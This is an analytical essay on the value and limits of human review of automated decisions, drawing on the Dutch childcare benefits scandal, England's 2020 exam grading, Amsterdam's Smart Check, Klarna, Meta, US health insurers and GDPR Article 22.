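The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to help select childcare benefit claims for checks, and officials then made the decisions. As Alon-Barkat and Busuioc explain, the model used nationality to predict risk, and the officials' decisions discriminated against minority groups.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc suggest two ways in which software could make an official's prejudice worse. It can act as a "moral buffer", so that she feels less responsible because the machine seems to be in charge. A high risk score can also give her an apparently neutral reason to act on a suspicion she already had. Both are plausible accounts of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, but the pair's experiments with Dutch civil servants don't give either much support.

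The harm can occur even when officials are not prejudiced. Imagine 1,000 families with Dutch nationality and 1,000 without, where 5 percent of each group have made a mistake in their claims. A model flags 100 of the Dutch families and 400 of the others, and is no better than chance at finding mistakes within either group. Officials then check every flagged claim without error. They will find five mistakes among the Dutch families and 20 among the others, although each group made 50. Every finding is correct, yet non-Dutch families are four times as likely to face a demand for repayment. The officials cannot correct this imbalance because they never see the unflagged claims.

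The repayment rule made these findings far more damaging. Parents who had made a small error could be forced to repay a whole year's allowance, and over several years the debt often reached tens of thousands of euros. An official who applied the rule correctly could still ruin a family over a missing document. Appeals did not help much, because the highest administrative court accepted this strict reading of the law until 2019.

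In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that the treatment of these parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government promised affected parents €30,000 each and resigned in January 2021. The resignation is strong evidence of a political crisis, but it does not show how much of the public's anger was about the algorithm. Many people would presumably have been just as angry about the repayments if officials had chosen the families by hand.

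### England's exam grades in 2020

Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved both bad decisions and a loss of legitimacy, so they cannot show whether one can happen without the other. England's 2020 exam grades are a better test because the regulator thought its model had worked.

The government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic. It asked Ofqual, the exams regulator, to base grades on teachers' assessments while keeping results close to those of earlier years. Teachers gave each pupil a grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. A statistical model then adjusted the grades, partly using the school's past results.

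According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), the model lowered 39.1 percent of the grades that teachers had given at A level, the qualification that decides most university places, and raised 2.2 percent. About two-thirds of A-level pupils had at least one grade lowered. Pupils received these results on 13 August. On 17 August the government abandoned the model and gave each pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's (UK government, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*).

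Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, wrote in a statement (Ofqual, 2020) that the approach had failed to win public confidence even when "operating exactly as we had intended". He thought a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable. Unlike pupils with disappointing exam results, these pupils had been marked down without getting a chance to do well in an exam.

This supports the claim that legitimacy is separate from performance, at least if performance means meeting the designers' own targets. The law governing Ofqual already separates the two. Taylor told the UK Parliament that grades must be valid, maintain standards and command public confidence. A document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) lists standards and confidence as distinct objectives, and Ofqual could not achieve both in August 2020.

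Human judgement made the results less consistent. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 12.9 percentage points compared with 2019. It rose by 22.1 points in music but by only 9.0 in maths, so the same grade became easier to get in some subjects than in others. The change also varied between types of school:

| Type of school | A or above in 2019 | Model's grades, 2020 | Final grades, 2020 |
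|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) schools | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Academies (state-funded) | 23.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% |
| Sixth-form colleges | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |

The model favoured private schools, as critics had complained, mainly because it left teachers' grades unchanged where classes were too small for reliable statistics. Such classes accounted for about 8 percent of A-level entries at private schools and 0.6 percent at sixth-form colleges. But switching to teachers' grades widened the gap in top grades from 26.7 points to 28.9. More private school pupils were close to an A, and the gap at grade C and above was smaller than in 2019, so the wider gap in top grades does not mean that private school teachers were more generous overall.

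The teachers' grades were much higher than the model's, so public support for them does not show that people preferred human judgement and accepted some inconsistency in return. The few pupils who had done better under the model kept its grades, so nobody had to accept a worse result to have human judgement. A model that raised as many grades as it lowered would have been a fairer test. The education secretary nevertheless encouraged the view that the public preferred human judgement by promising for 2021 to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms", as quoted in the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*.

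Teachers' grades did not restore trust either. In a survey from late 2020, reported in Ofqual's *Perceptions of AS and A levels, GCSEs, and Applied General qualifications* (2021), 82 percent of respondents agreed that A levels were trusted qualifications in general, but only 29 percent agreed about that year's A levels, even though most pupils by then had the grades their teachers had chosen. The low figure could reflect the withdrawn model, the inflated grades or the absence of exams. Whittaker, in *Understanding of exams plummets after switch to teacher grades*, reports a similar gap in how well people understood the 2021 qualifications, when no algorithm was involved.

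Reviewing more individual results would have changed little. Ofqual had estimated that the model would be unfair to bright pupils at historically weak schools in about 0.2 percent of cases, and expected appeals to fix these. Even if all of these cases were lowered A-level grades, they would be only one in 200 of the grades the model lowered. The rest were results the model was supposed to produce. The Office for Statistics Regulation still thinks somebody should have checked the grades furthest below a teacher's prediction before pupils saw them. Such a check would have corrected few grades, so the better argument for it is that it might have alerted Ofqual to the coming anger.

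### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid the mistakes that had caused the childcare scandal when it built Smart Check, a model that predicted which welfare applications needed investigation. Staff had previously done this by hand. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model used 15 pieces of information, none of them gender, nationality or ethnic background. Its designers chose a type of algorithm whose workings people could inspect, and they tested it on past applications before it affected anyone.

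A flagged applicant did not automatically lose anything, because an enforcement employee would check the model's label, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. But that employee could demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit her home. This follow-up protected an honest applicant from a wrongful refusal, but it did not protect her from wrongful suspicion, and the investigation itself harmed her.

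In the first test, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The designers changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, and the gap nearly disappeared. When the city used it on real applications from June to August 2023, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

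The designers also had to decide what fairness meant. Figures for the original model show why this was difficult:

| Applicants | Flagged per 100 | Wrongly flagged per 100 | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 34.6 | 13.7 | 39.6% |
| Non-Dutch | 53.0 | 17.7 | 33.3% |

In Amsterdam, non-Dutch applicants faced more wrongful investigations, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. When the true rate of problems differs between groups, reducing one kind of unfairness tends to increase the other. The city chose to equalise the number of people wrongly flagged per 100 across groups, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. An investigator reviewing a single file could not see or change this choice.

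The old manual process was also biased, wrongly selecting women more often than men, so simply returning to human screening would not remove bias. But the model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations and increase the proportion that found a real problem. In the pilot, it mostly increased investigations, while that proportion barely changed. Amsterdam announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the project.

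The Max Planck Society says instead that mounting criticism led the city to suspend the program in 2025. Lighthouse Reports had the city's documents and results from the pilot, so its account is probably more reliable. If so, Smart Check ended mainly because it failed the city's own tests, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a system works but the public rejects it.

Some people objected to the idea itself. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) identifies Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner, as an informal adviser to the city. According to an article from the Pulitzer Center, he saw "unfixable problems" in using the algorithm on real people. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, was proud of the system and thought it could remove bias. Better results might have satisfied de Koning but not de Zwart. Nobody appears to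 have surveyed the applicants, although the British and American experiments with benefit recipients suggest that applicants would have been warier than other residents.

### What a reviewer could have prevented

| Case | People's role | What careful review could fix | What it would leave in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Few staff checks; tribunal appeals | Debts that payslips disproved | An unlawful method |
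| Childcare benefits | Officials decided flagged cases | Mistaken findings about flagged families | Selection by nationality; harsh repayments |
| Exam grades | Teachers supplied grades and rankings; appeals | A few anomalous grades | Lower grades without a chance to sit an exam |
| Smart Check | Investigators checked flagged applications | Wrongful refusals | Needless investigations |

Robodebt is the strongest case for human review. If staff had obtained payslips before raising each debt, they would probably have prevented most of the harm. But they would have been replacing Robodebt's method with the older one rather than reviewing its decisions in any useful sense. If they had only been allowed to check whether the software had divided the income correctly, they would have approved nearly every unlawful debt.

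Appeals would have been more useful if a successful one could change the rule for everyone. Australia's tribunal reached the right answer on Robodebt years before the government stopped the scheme. In England, an appeal could correct an anomaly, but a pupil could not argue that her school's history should not count against her. An appeal body that reports repeated faults, with a deadline for ministers to respond, might have shortened Robodebt considerably. It would have helped the Dutch parents less while the highest court still agreed with the tax authority.

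The speed of repair probably also depended on who was affected. The exam model lasted four days after A-level results came out, while Robodebt lasted over four years. Hundreds of thousands of pupils received their grades on the same morning, and they had parents, teachers and universities to speak for them. Robodebt's letters went out over several years to people ministers had associated with fraud, who often did not know that others had the same problem. The Royal Commission found that nobody consulted outside groups with an interest in welfare before the launch. Institutions can therefore lose legitimacy among the people they harm long before anyone in power has a reason to notice.

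In Amsterdam, the most effective oversight came from people who looked at results across all applicants and were willing to stop the project. Their role was closer to that of a human over the loop than to that of a reviewer of individual decisions. The city found the new bias within months because it had planned to compare error rates between groups.

### The limits of inquiry evidence

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so a collection of inquiry reports can make human review look less useful than it is. Suppose 900 agencies use automated systems with reviewers and 100 use them without, and reviewers halve the risk of a scandal from 2 percent to 1 percent. We would then expect nine scandals with reviewers and two without. Anybody who studied only those 11 scandals would find reviewers in most of them and might conclude that reviewers were useless. The Dutch case shows that having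 officials in the process is not enough to prevent serious harm, but not how often officials do prevent it.

Public inquiries are much better at finding out who knew what than at showing how staff would have decided the same cases. The Robodebt Commission heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents, and from this evidence it established that officials had received legal warnings. It did not run the older process and the new one side by side on similar files. The 20,000 cases that staff had reviewed each year were the ones most likely to contain an overpayment, so their error rate would be a poor guide to how staff would have handled all 866,857.

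People who give evidence after a failure may also have reasons to favour one explanation. Less than three weeks after results day, Taylor, who headed the organisation that had built the algorithm, said that no algorithm could have succeeded. His view has some independent support, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used different models and had to withdraw theirs too. But all four nations attempted much the same task in the same few months, so their results are not independent tests of his view. The Office for Statistics Regulation agreed that the task had been extremely difficult, but thought that more openness about the models' limits and wider expert criticism might have helped.

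Its own review relied on meetings with the regulators and published documents, not a new survey of pupils. It concluded that all four models had failed to command public confidence, and could cite widespread complaints and the withdrawal of the grades as evidence, but not a measured fall in trust. The Robodebt Commission likewise investigated the scheme's human and economic effects, which are distinct from its effect on Australians' trust in their government.

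Ofqual's survey is a partial exception because it covers qualifications in general every year. Overall confidence in A levels rose after the 2020 results, but the share of young people who agreed that A levels are trusted qualifications fell from 86 to 80 percent. The survey cannot prove that the grading model caused the fall but, as with benefit claimants, the overall figure did not reflect the views of the people most affected.

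Ofqual commissioned a more useful survey for the teacher-assessed grades of 2021. It ran in four waves from March to September, so Ofqual could compare opinions before the assessments, after them and after the results. An agency that plans to automate benefit decisions could survey its claimants in the same way, provided it runs the first wave before it switches the system on.

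## Company values and long-term strategy

Advocates of human review say that it prevents a loss of public trust and also protects an organisation's stated values and its leaders' long-term strategic intent. Surveys before and after a launch can measure changes in trust, but they can't show whether an agency's decisions still serve its own purposes, because an organisation can stray far from those while its customers are content. There is much less evidence on values and strategy than on trust, and much of it is companies' descriptions of themselves.

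### Aims that nobody wrote down

To automate a decision, an organisation needs a target that software can measure, such as the share of loans repaid. The organisation's aims are usually broader, and some are never written down because they seemed too obvious to mention or because nobody foresaw the case in which they would matter. Software can then undermine these aims as it gets better at meeting the target. Its performance figures will improve while this happens, but a reviewer who understands the aims may notice the problem.

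Customer service departments, for example, often track containment, the share of conversations that a chatbot finishes without passing the customer to a person. Wilson (2026) warns in *Klarna’s AI Customer Service Roadmap* that this figure can hide customers who gave up. Suppose a widow asks a bank's chatbot how to close her late husband's account, and it sends her three times to a page that asks for his password. She gives up, and the software counts the conversation as contained. Any employee who read the transcript would see that the bank had treated her badly, even if no rule covered her situation.

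The bank could respond by writing a rule that tells the chatbot to pass bereavement cases to staff. It would then no longer need a reviewer to spot them. Current language models can also compare transcripts with a company's written values, in far greater numbers than any team of people could. So the argument justifies human review only for aims that the organisation hasn't managed to express. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) repeats a question from Boddington's work on AI ethics about whether people can fully articulate their most fundamental values. If they can't, written instructions will always leave some of those values out.

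But reviewers have to learn the unwritten aims too, from colleagues and from seeing what the company rewards. A contractor in her second week, paid by the number of files she closes, may have less information about the bank's values than a chatbot with the whole staff handbook in its instructions.

### Reviewers with goals of their own

Even an experienced reviewer may want something different from the leader who set the strategy. Tschiatschek and colleagues distinguish a strategic decision-maker, who chooses the algorithm and its long-term goals, from a practical decision-maker, who reviews its recommendations and decides individual cases. In their example, an employment service uses software to predict each job seeker's chances and recommend, say, a funded training course, and a caseworker makes the final decision.

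In their model, the leader chooses the algorithm A that gives the highest value of

F(A) = g(A) + w₁ρ₁(A) + w₂ρ₂(A) + …

Here g is the main objective, such as getting people into work. Each ρ is a statistic about society that the leader also cares about, such as the change in unemployment among women, and each w is the weight the leader gives it. The algorithm's decisions reach the public only after caseworkers have had a chance to change them. If caseworkers can change anything they like, the leader has no control over the result. Tschiatschek and colleagues also prove that a leader who ignores the caseworkers can pick the wrong algorithm even when caseworkers may change only a small fraction of decisions. A cautious leader could assume that the caseworkers will do their worst within that limit and choose the algorithm that holds up best, though this seems a pessimistic way to run an employment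 service.

Caseworkers often have good reasons to depart from a recommendation, because they meet the job seeker and learn things that aren't in the software's data. Meeting the job seeker can also let prejudice influence their decisions. But the leader's goal can fail even when every caseworker is fair and understands it.

Suppose the service wants men and women to have the same chance of a training place. In the north, 900 men and 100 women apply, and caseworkers accept half of each group. In the south, 100 men and 900 women apply, but a smaller budget lets caseworkers accept only a tenth of each group. Every caseworker treats men and women identically, yet 46 percent of the men and only 14 percent of the women get a place, a gap that nobody in either office could see from their own files.

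Tschiatschek and colleagues also ran simulations on an old dataset of house prices in 506 areas of Boston. Their model predicted whether prices in an area were above the median. They penalized the model when its decisions varied with the proportion of black residents or with the property tax rate. They then found that a wide range of other weights on these two values would have changed no more than 1 percent of the decisions. They conclude that a reviewer who can change just 1 percent of decisions, about five of the 506, takes over some of the leader's power to choose the values.

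A less alarming reading of this result is that if very different weights lead to nearly the same decisions, the choice between them affected few areas. But whether five decisions matter depends on which ones they are.

In a second, more troubling simulation, the outcomes moved away from the leader's values as the reviewer corrected more of the model's decisions to match true house prices. This happened because the real data contained the patterns the penalty was meant to suppress. A conscientious expert can therefore undo a policy by correcting decisions that look like mistakes because they depart from the pattern the policy is meant to change.

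They also simulated reviewers working separately on two groups of areas, and compared them with a single policy applied everywhere. On the race measure, where lower is better, reviewers who corrected decisions to match the true prices scored 7.99, worse than the single policy's 6.65. Reviewers who pursued the leader's values within their own group did somewhat better than the single policy on race, at 5.94, but worse on property tax, at 3.88 against 3.40. Accuracy stayed between 45 and 55 percent under all three approaches, roughly what a coin toss would achieve. The example of the two training offices is enough to make the argument about local decisions without this experiment. But all of this evidence is arithmetic and simulation, so it shows that reviewers could defeat a leader's strategy, not how often real reviewers do.

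The remedies they suggest take fairly little effort. Leaders should tell reviewers which values they are meant to serve, examine why anyone often departs from the recommendations, and show reviewers running totals for the whole organisation. With those totals, the southern office could at least have asked for a larger budget.

### A bank that wants first-time borrowers

This could happen in a company. The leaders of a hypothetical bank want to win customers whom other banks ignore, and they accept some losses now in return for decades of business. They build a model around that aim, and it approves 400 first-time borrowers. Of these, 300 have some record of paying regular bills, so rival banks would probably lend to them too. The other 100 have no record at all.

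Suppose each default costs the bank £1,000, while each borrower who repays brings in £100 this year and £300 over later years.

| Borrowers | Defaults | Result this year | Profit in later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 with some record | 12 | +£16,800 | £86,400 |
| 100 with no record | 12 | −£3,200 | £26,400 |

Loan officers review every approval, and the bank judges them on this year's defaults. They refuse all 100 applicants the strategy was meant to reach. Each refusal is easy to defend, because these applicants are three times as likely to default as the others and, as a group, lose the bank money this year. Defaults fall from 24 to 12, but the bank gives up £26,400 of later profit to save £3,200 now.

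This would look like a success by most of the usual measures. The officers changed a quarter of the model's approvals, so nobody could accuse them of rubber-stamping, and the default rate fell. An auditor who opened any of the 100 files would find a cautious decision with a sensible reason. To see the problem, the bank would have to count how many people with no record it lent to and compare that with its plan.

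The example reverses the argument about unwritten aims, because here the software supports the strategy and the people work against it. If the bank had trained its model on this year's defaults and told the officers about its plans, the officers might have rescued the 100. Whether the officers protect the strategy depends on whether they know about it and what the bank pays them for. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were likewise paid only for picking good performers.

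The officers could also be right. Perhaps half of the 100 work at a factory that the officers know is about to close, and the model doesn't have that information. Refusing those applicants would help the strategy, since the bank wants customers it can keep. The override rate doesn't show whether officers acted on local knowledge or out of fear of a bad annual review. The bank would learn more by asking officers to record which fact the model lacked. "Has no credit history" would not count, because the model already had that information.

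### Directors who rely on software

The board of this bank has the same problem on a larger scale. It is responsible for the strategy and may use software both to choose it and to carry it out.

In English-speaking countries, courts usually refuse to second-guess directors' business decisions. Under the business judgment rule, as American lawyers call it, directors are not liable for a decision that turns out badly if they acted in good faith, with reasonable care, and in the honest belief that it would benefit the company. *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) points out that this deference assumes the decision was mainly the directors' own. Courts defer because directors have the information, understand the context and exercise the discretion. Those reasons are weaker if a board adopts the output of a system it can't understand or question.

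Montagnani and Passador support this with rulings about human advisers. In *Del Monte* (2011), a Delaware court faulted directors for relying on financial advisers with conflicts of interest without questioning them properly. Montagnani and Passador think courts will increasingly expect the same care with AI, especially if the vendor's interests differ from the company's. They imagine a program that recommends companies to buy. A director secretly holds a stake in the firm that sells the program, and its training data favours targets the director would profit from. The program's advice would be compromised even if the director never touched it.

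Section 172 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to have regard to the company's long-term success and its effects on other people. Montagnani and Passador argue that directors may breach their duties if they rely on a system that accounts only for shareholder returns and filters out environmental and social information, particularly if the directors indirectly benefit from the omission.

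Montagnani and Passador argue that as AI tools become standard for analysing risk, failing to use them could itself breach a board's duty of care. Directors keep their claim to deference by exercising judgement over the tools and being able to prove it with records of their deliberations, a procedure for handling strange outputs, and notes of when they disagreed with the software. Montagnani and Passador also recognise the danger that a board could produce these documents without exercising any judgement. Meyer and Rowan described this kind of decoupling in 1977.

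If this account of the law is correct, it illustrates how legitimacy can be separate from performance. A court applying the rule asks whether the directors did the work that entitles them to deference, not whether their decision made money. But the argument is a prediction about what courts will do, and directors have always relied on experts, such as actuaries, whose work they couldn't check in detail. A court could decide that a well-tested model deserves at least as much trust as an actuary.

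The argument also does not imply that a person must approve each decision further down the company. The bank's directors could study their lending model closely and still know nothing about the 100 refusals. To exercise informed judgement over the strategy, they would need to know both how the model works and what the loan officers do with its output.

### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish bank that lets shoppers pay later, is the best-known company to have reversed course on automation. Its customer service agents mainly answer questions, so most of their work isn't human review. It becomes review on appeal when a customer disputes a charge that the agent can cancel.

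Klarna stopped hiring in late 2023, and its staff fell from about 4,500 to 3,500 in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Its chatbot did the work of 700 agents and resolved cases nine minutes faster than people. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that he wanted customers to know there would "be always a human if you want".

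Klarna's reversal was much smaller than the headlines suggested. The new scheme began with two freelance agents, and a spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first". Klarna had also never stopped using people for customer service. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* mentions a few thousand outsourced human agents still working for Klarna at the time.

Automation then continued to grow. By November 2025, CXM (2025) reports, the chatbot did the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million, or roughly $70,000 per agent. In February 2026 Siemiatkowski told Charter that human support would become "the VIP treatment", and that enthusiastic customers working a few hours at a time would provide some of it. According to Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, customers start with the AI assistant and can ask for a person or a callback if it can't solve the problem.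 In November 2026 Klarna opened a waiting list for another assistant, which shops and makes bookings for customers (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026).

Siemiatkowski's 2025 explanation fits the argument about unwritten aims quite well, because a target that was easy to measure had crowded out one that wasn't. But the person who noticed this, or at least said so in public, was the chief executive. None of these accounts describes a customer service agent who saw the problem in individual cases and got the policy changed. His stated reasons were quality and, in a remark that Wilson quotes, the "brand perspective", and a company could care about both even if it valued nothing beyond keeping its customers.

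The idea of VIP treatment is some evidence against the values explanation. A customer who has fallen behind on payments and believes Klarna has made a mistake needs a person more than a wealthy customer with a question about delivery does. If human support becomes a reward for valuable customers, it will help the brand but do little to help people contest decisions. The annual report doesn't limit the right to ask for a person to valuable customers, so whether ordinary customers can contest decisions in practice depends largely on how long they have to wait.

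After a phone call or chat with first-line support, Klarna asks customers whether it solved their problem and how satisfied they were. The answers don't settle whether it is fulfilling its stated mission, which includes helping people save money and worry less about their finances. A customer who gets quick, friendly help to postpone a bill, and then buys something else she can't afford, might give full marks on both questions. The bank also classifies every complaint by its root cause and sends regular reports to senior management, which is a sensible way to let individual cases influence policy. The number of policies that changed as a result would be better evidence of its values than a description of the procedure.

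Lunar, a Nordic online bank, reports the opposite. Its technology chief told Realtid that 80 percent of customer sessions now end without a human, and that 70 percent of those get the top satisfaction score in the bank's own surveys, a higher share than when people handled every session (Andersen (2026), in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga*).

The comparison is unfair because the AI's score leaves out the 20 percent of sessions that went to people, which were presumably the hardest. Suppose human agents used to get top marks in 75 percent of the easy sessions and 30 percent of the hard ones, or 66 percent overall. The AI's 70 percent would look like an improvement, even though it did worse than people on the easy sessions. The AI may still be better, and Lunar could find out by sending a random sample of easy sessions to its staff.

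### Meta's risk reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has automated a kind of review closely tied to its values. For years, employees reviewed new features before launch to judge whether they could violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. They reviewed products rather than decisions about individuals, but a single product decision can affect billions of people.

In May 2025, the American broadcaster NPR obtained internal documents about Meta's plan to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* explains that the AI would decide instantly whether to approve a project. People could still review high-risk cases, but not by default. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions. According to WYSU's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*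 (2025), the documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

Meta defends its automation by distinguishing routine questions from difficult ones. Sherman, a Meta executive, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that automation was for areas that don't need "nuanced discussion about what's the right way to do it". For instance, a new product might have to pass an automated check against human-written rules on deleting data before its final human review. If the check flags an issue, or an issue arises that the rules don't cover, the case goes to a person.

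This design is reasonable if the system can recognise what its rules don't cover, which is difficult when a company's aims are unwritten. A feature might comply with every data rule and still encourage teenagers to compare their bodies, and an automated check for broken rules would not flag it. If Meta automated 900 of every 1,000 reviews, and 1 percent of those concealed such a problem, nine features would launch without anyone having considered it. The old teams must have missed some of these problems too, but nobody outside the company knows how many.

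Former Meta employees disagree about automating the company's risk assessments. One former executive expected it to create higher risks (TechRepublic, *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*). A former Facebook policy director thought that a company wanting both speed and quality had to use more AI, with people checking it. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) of EPIC, an American privacy group, argue in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that AI is unsuited to the task and that Meta is putting profit first.

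In March 2026 the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products wrote that AI was now at the core of the review program, where it finds the legal requirements that apply, fills in documents and looks for problems during development (Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*). Protti says that this makes reviews faster and more accurate and strengthens experts' decisions. This is evidence about the quality of reviews, but it comes from the person in charge of the program. Accuracy in finding known problems also wouldn't show that the company had become better at noticing new ones.

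Law seems to have influenced where Meta kept people involved. heise online's *Internal documents* reports that Meta's plan exempted the European Union because legal requirements there are stricter. If Meta had kept human reviewers mainly to protect its own values, it would have had the same reason to keep them everywhere. In the United States, an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission has required privacy reviews of product updates since 2012, but it evidently allowed software to do much of the work.

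Whether a reviewer can stop a launch may matter more than who the reviewer is. EMARKETER cites a report in The Information that Meta's privacy teams might lose their authority to delay products. Without that authority, a human reviewer could recognize that a product violates the company's values but be unable to delay its launch.

Meta's leaders may also have changed what they wanted. Employees heard about the new process not long after the company ended its fact-checking program and relaxed its rules on hate speech. The Public's Radio describes the changes together as a shift towards less restricted speech and faster updates. If so, reviewers who kept delaying products for the old reasons would have been working against a strategy they didn't share, as the bank's loan officers were. Removing them served the leaders' strategy. Whether it also betrayed the company's values depends on whether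 "values" means what its current leaders value or what the company has promised users, and advocates of human review rarely say which they mean.

### The Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is a more independent form of human review. Meta pays for it through a trust and has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts. The Board also recommends policy changes, which Meta may reject.

Unusually, outsiders can trace what happened to reviewers' objections, because Meta publishes its responses. According to Meta's report on the second half of 2025, the Board made similar recommendations in three cases, which concerned posts about a Kurdish leader's imprisonment, an Al Jazeera news story and a drill rap song. The objection reached the people who set policy, but the company was still tracking its work on the recommendations more than four years after the first case, in 2021.

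Abiri objects that the Board can make Meta's decision-making process more legitimate without affecting the company's right to decide. In January 2025, for example, Meta's leaders ended the fact-checking program in the United States and rewrote the company's hate speech rules. In April, the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, but it could not reverse them. It could only continue applying the new rules to the posts brought before it.

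No electorate chose the Board's members either, so giving them a veto over policy would move power over public speech from one small group to another, though perhaps to a more careful one. A defender of Meta could reply that a company doesn't need a mandate to set the rules of its own service, any more than a newspaper needs one to reject a letter. That reply is more persuasive for a small forum, whose users can easily go elsewhere, than for a service that most of a user's friends and customers use.

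The Oversight Board's record is weak evidence of Meta's strategic intent. The Board judges Meta's decisions against the company's published standards and human rights principles, not against what Meta's leaders privately want the business to become, so it might do its job perfectly and still regularly obstruct their strategy.

### Insurance doctors who signed in seconds

Some human reviewers at US health insurers have barely slowed automated decisions. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims in which the treatment wasn't on Cigna's list of accepted treatments for the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 5,000 hours at one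 minute each.

Cigna disputed the report. It said the system sped up payments to doctors for routine procedures, and that the checks took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. This response addresses the charge that patients were denied treatment, but it doesn't explain what a doctor could contribute in 1.2 seconds, and patients could still end up with the bill.

Patients sued Cigna in California that year. Another group sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, claiming that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to stop paying for elderly patients' nursing home care too early. UnitedHealth denied that the tool made coverage decisions. In 2025, federal judges dismissed some of the claims in each case and let others go ahead, without deciding whether they were true.

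The UnitedHealth complaint alleges that more than 90 percent of the refusals patients appealed were overturned, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals. The reversal rate is alarming, but it is weak evidence about the other 9,980 refusals, since people with the strongest cases are more likely to appeal. It does suggest that whoever carried out the first review missed errors that a second review could find.

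These cases are better evidence about values than Klarna's, because an insurer that promises a doctor's judgement but provides only a signature has broken a standard it claims to follow. Establishing that doesn't require a survey of customers. Insurance law often requires a doctor to be involved in such refusals, so the signatures were useful even if the doctors read nothing.

If an insurer's leaders mainly wanted to pay fewer claims, doctors who signed every denial were doing what the leaders intended. Reviewers can therefore protect a company's strategy by abandoning its stated values. Anyone who recommends human review as a way to protect both has to explain what a reviewer should do when the strategy and the values conflict.

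### How to test for strategic intent

None of these companies has published a measure of whether human review kept its decisions in line with its long-term purpose, and no study appears to have measured this. The closest is the simulation with Boston house prices, in which the researchers invented the leader's values and therefore knew them exactly.

A company could do better without much new technology. Before the model goes live, the hypothetical bank could write down a numerical aim, such as how many people with no credit record will still be customers in five years. It could then randomly assign its branches to three groups: no human review, review by officers judged on this year's defaults, and review by officers told the five-year aim and judged on it. If the third group kept more of these customers than the first, human review would have protected the strategy. If the second group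 kept the fewest, review with the wrong incentives would have harmed the strategy more than no review.

The bank would also want to know whether its reviewers catch decisions that go against its aim but don't show up in the chosen number. Directors could read a random sample of decisions without knowing which branches they came from, and mark those that seem contrary to the bank's purpose. Two directors should mark each decision separately. If they often disagree, the bank doesn't have a single strategic intent for anyone to protect.

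Leaders' goals can easily change within five years. At Klarna, Siemiatkowski said in February 2025 that AI could already do every human job. By May, the company's position was that better human support was "the way of the future", and nine months later it was that human support was a service for VIPs. A reviewer who defended the company's strategy in any one of those months would soon have been defending an outdated one.

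## What laws and courts require of human review

A company can drop human review when its strategy changes, unless the law requires it. Legislators and judges in Europe, the UK and the United States have required human review in some form, and their reasons are evidence of why institutions want it. Review may be meant to correct errors, to respect a right of the person subject to the decision, or to make the institution's use of its power lawful.

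If human review is required only to correct errors, the requirement should matter less as software improves. If review is a right, a person can insist on it even when the software is accurate. If review is a condition of lawful authority, a decision made without it is unlawful even if the decision is correct and nobody complains.

### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

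Article 22 gives loan applicants the same rights however accurate the lender's software is, so it treats human review mainly as a right. It also comes close to making review a condition of lawful authority. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that the ban applies even if the person concerned never invokes it.

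The EU's Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on the score. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, which would not tell the applicant how it had weighted the information behind the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

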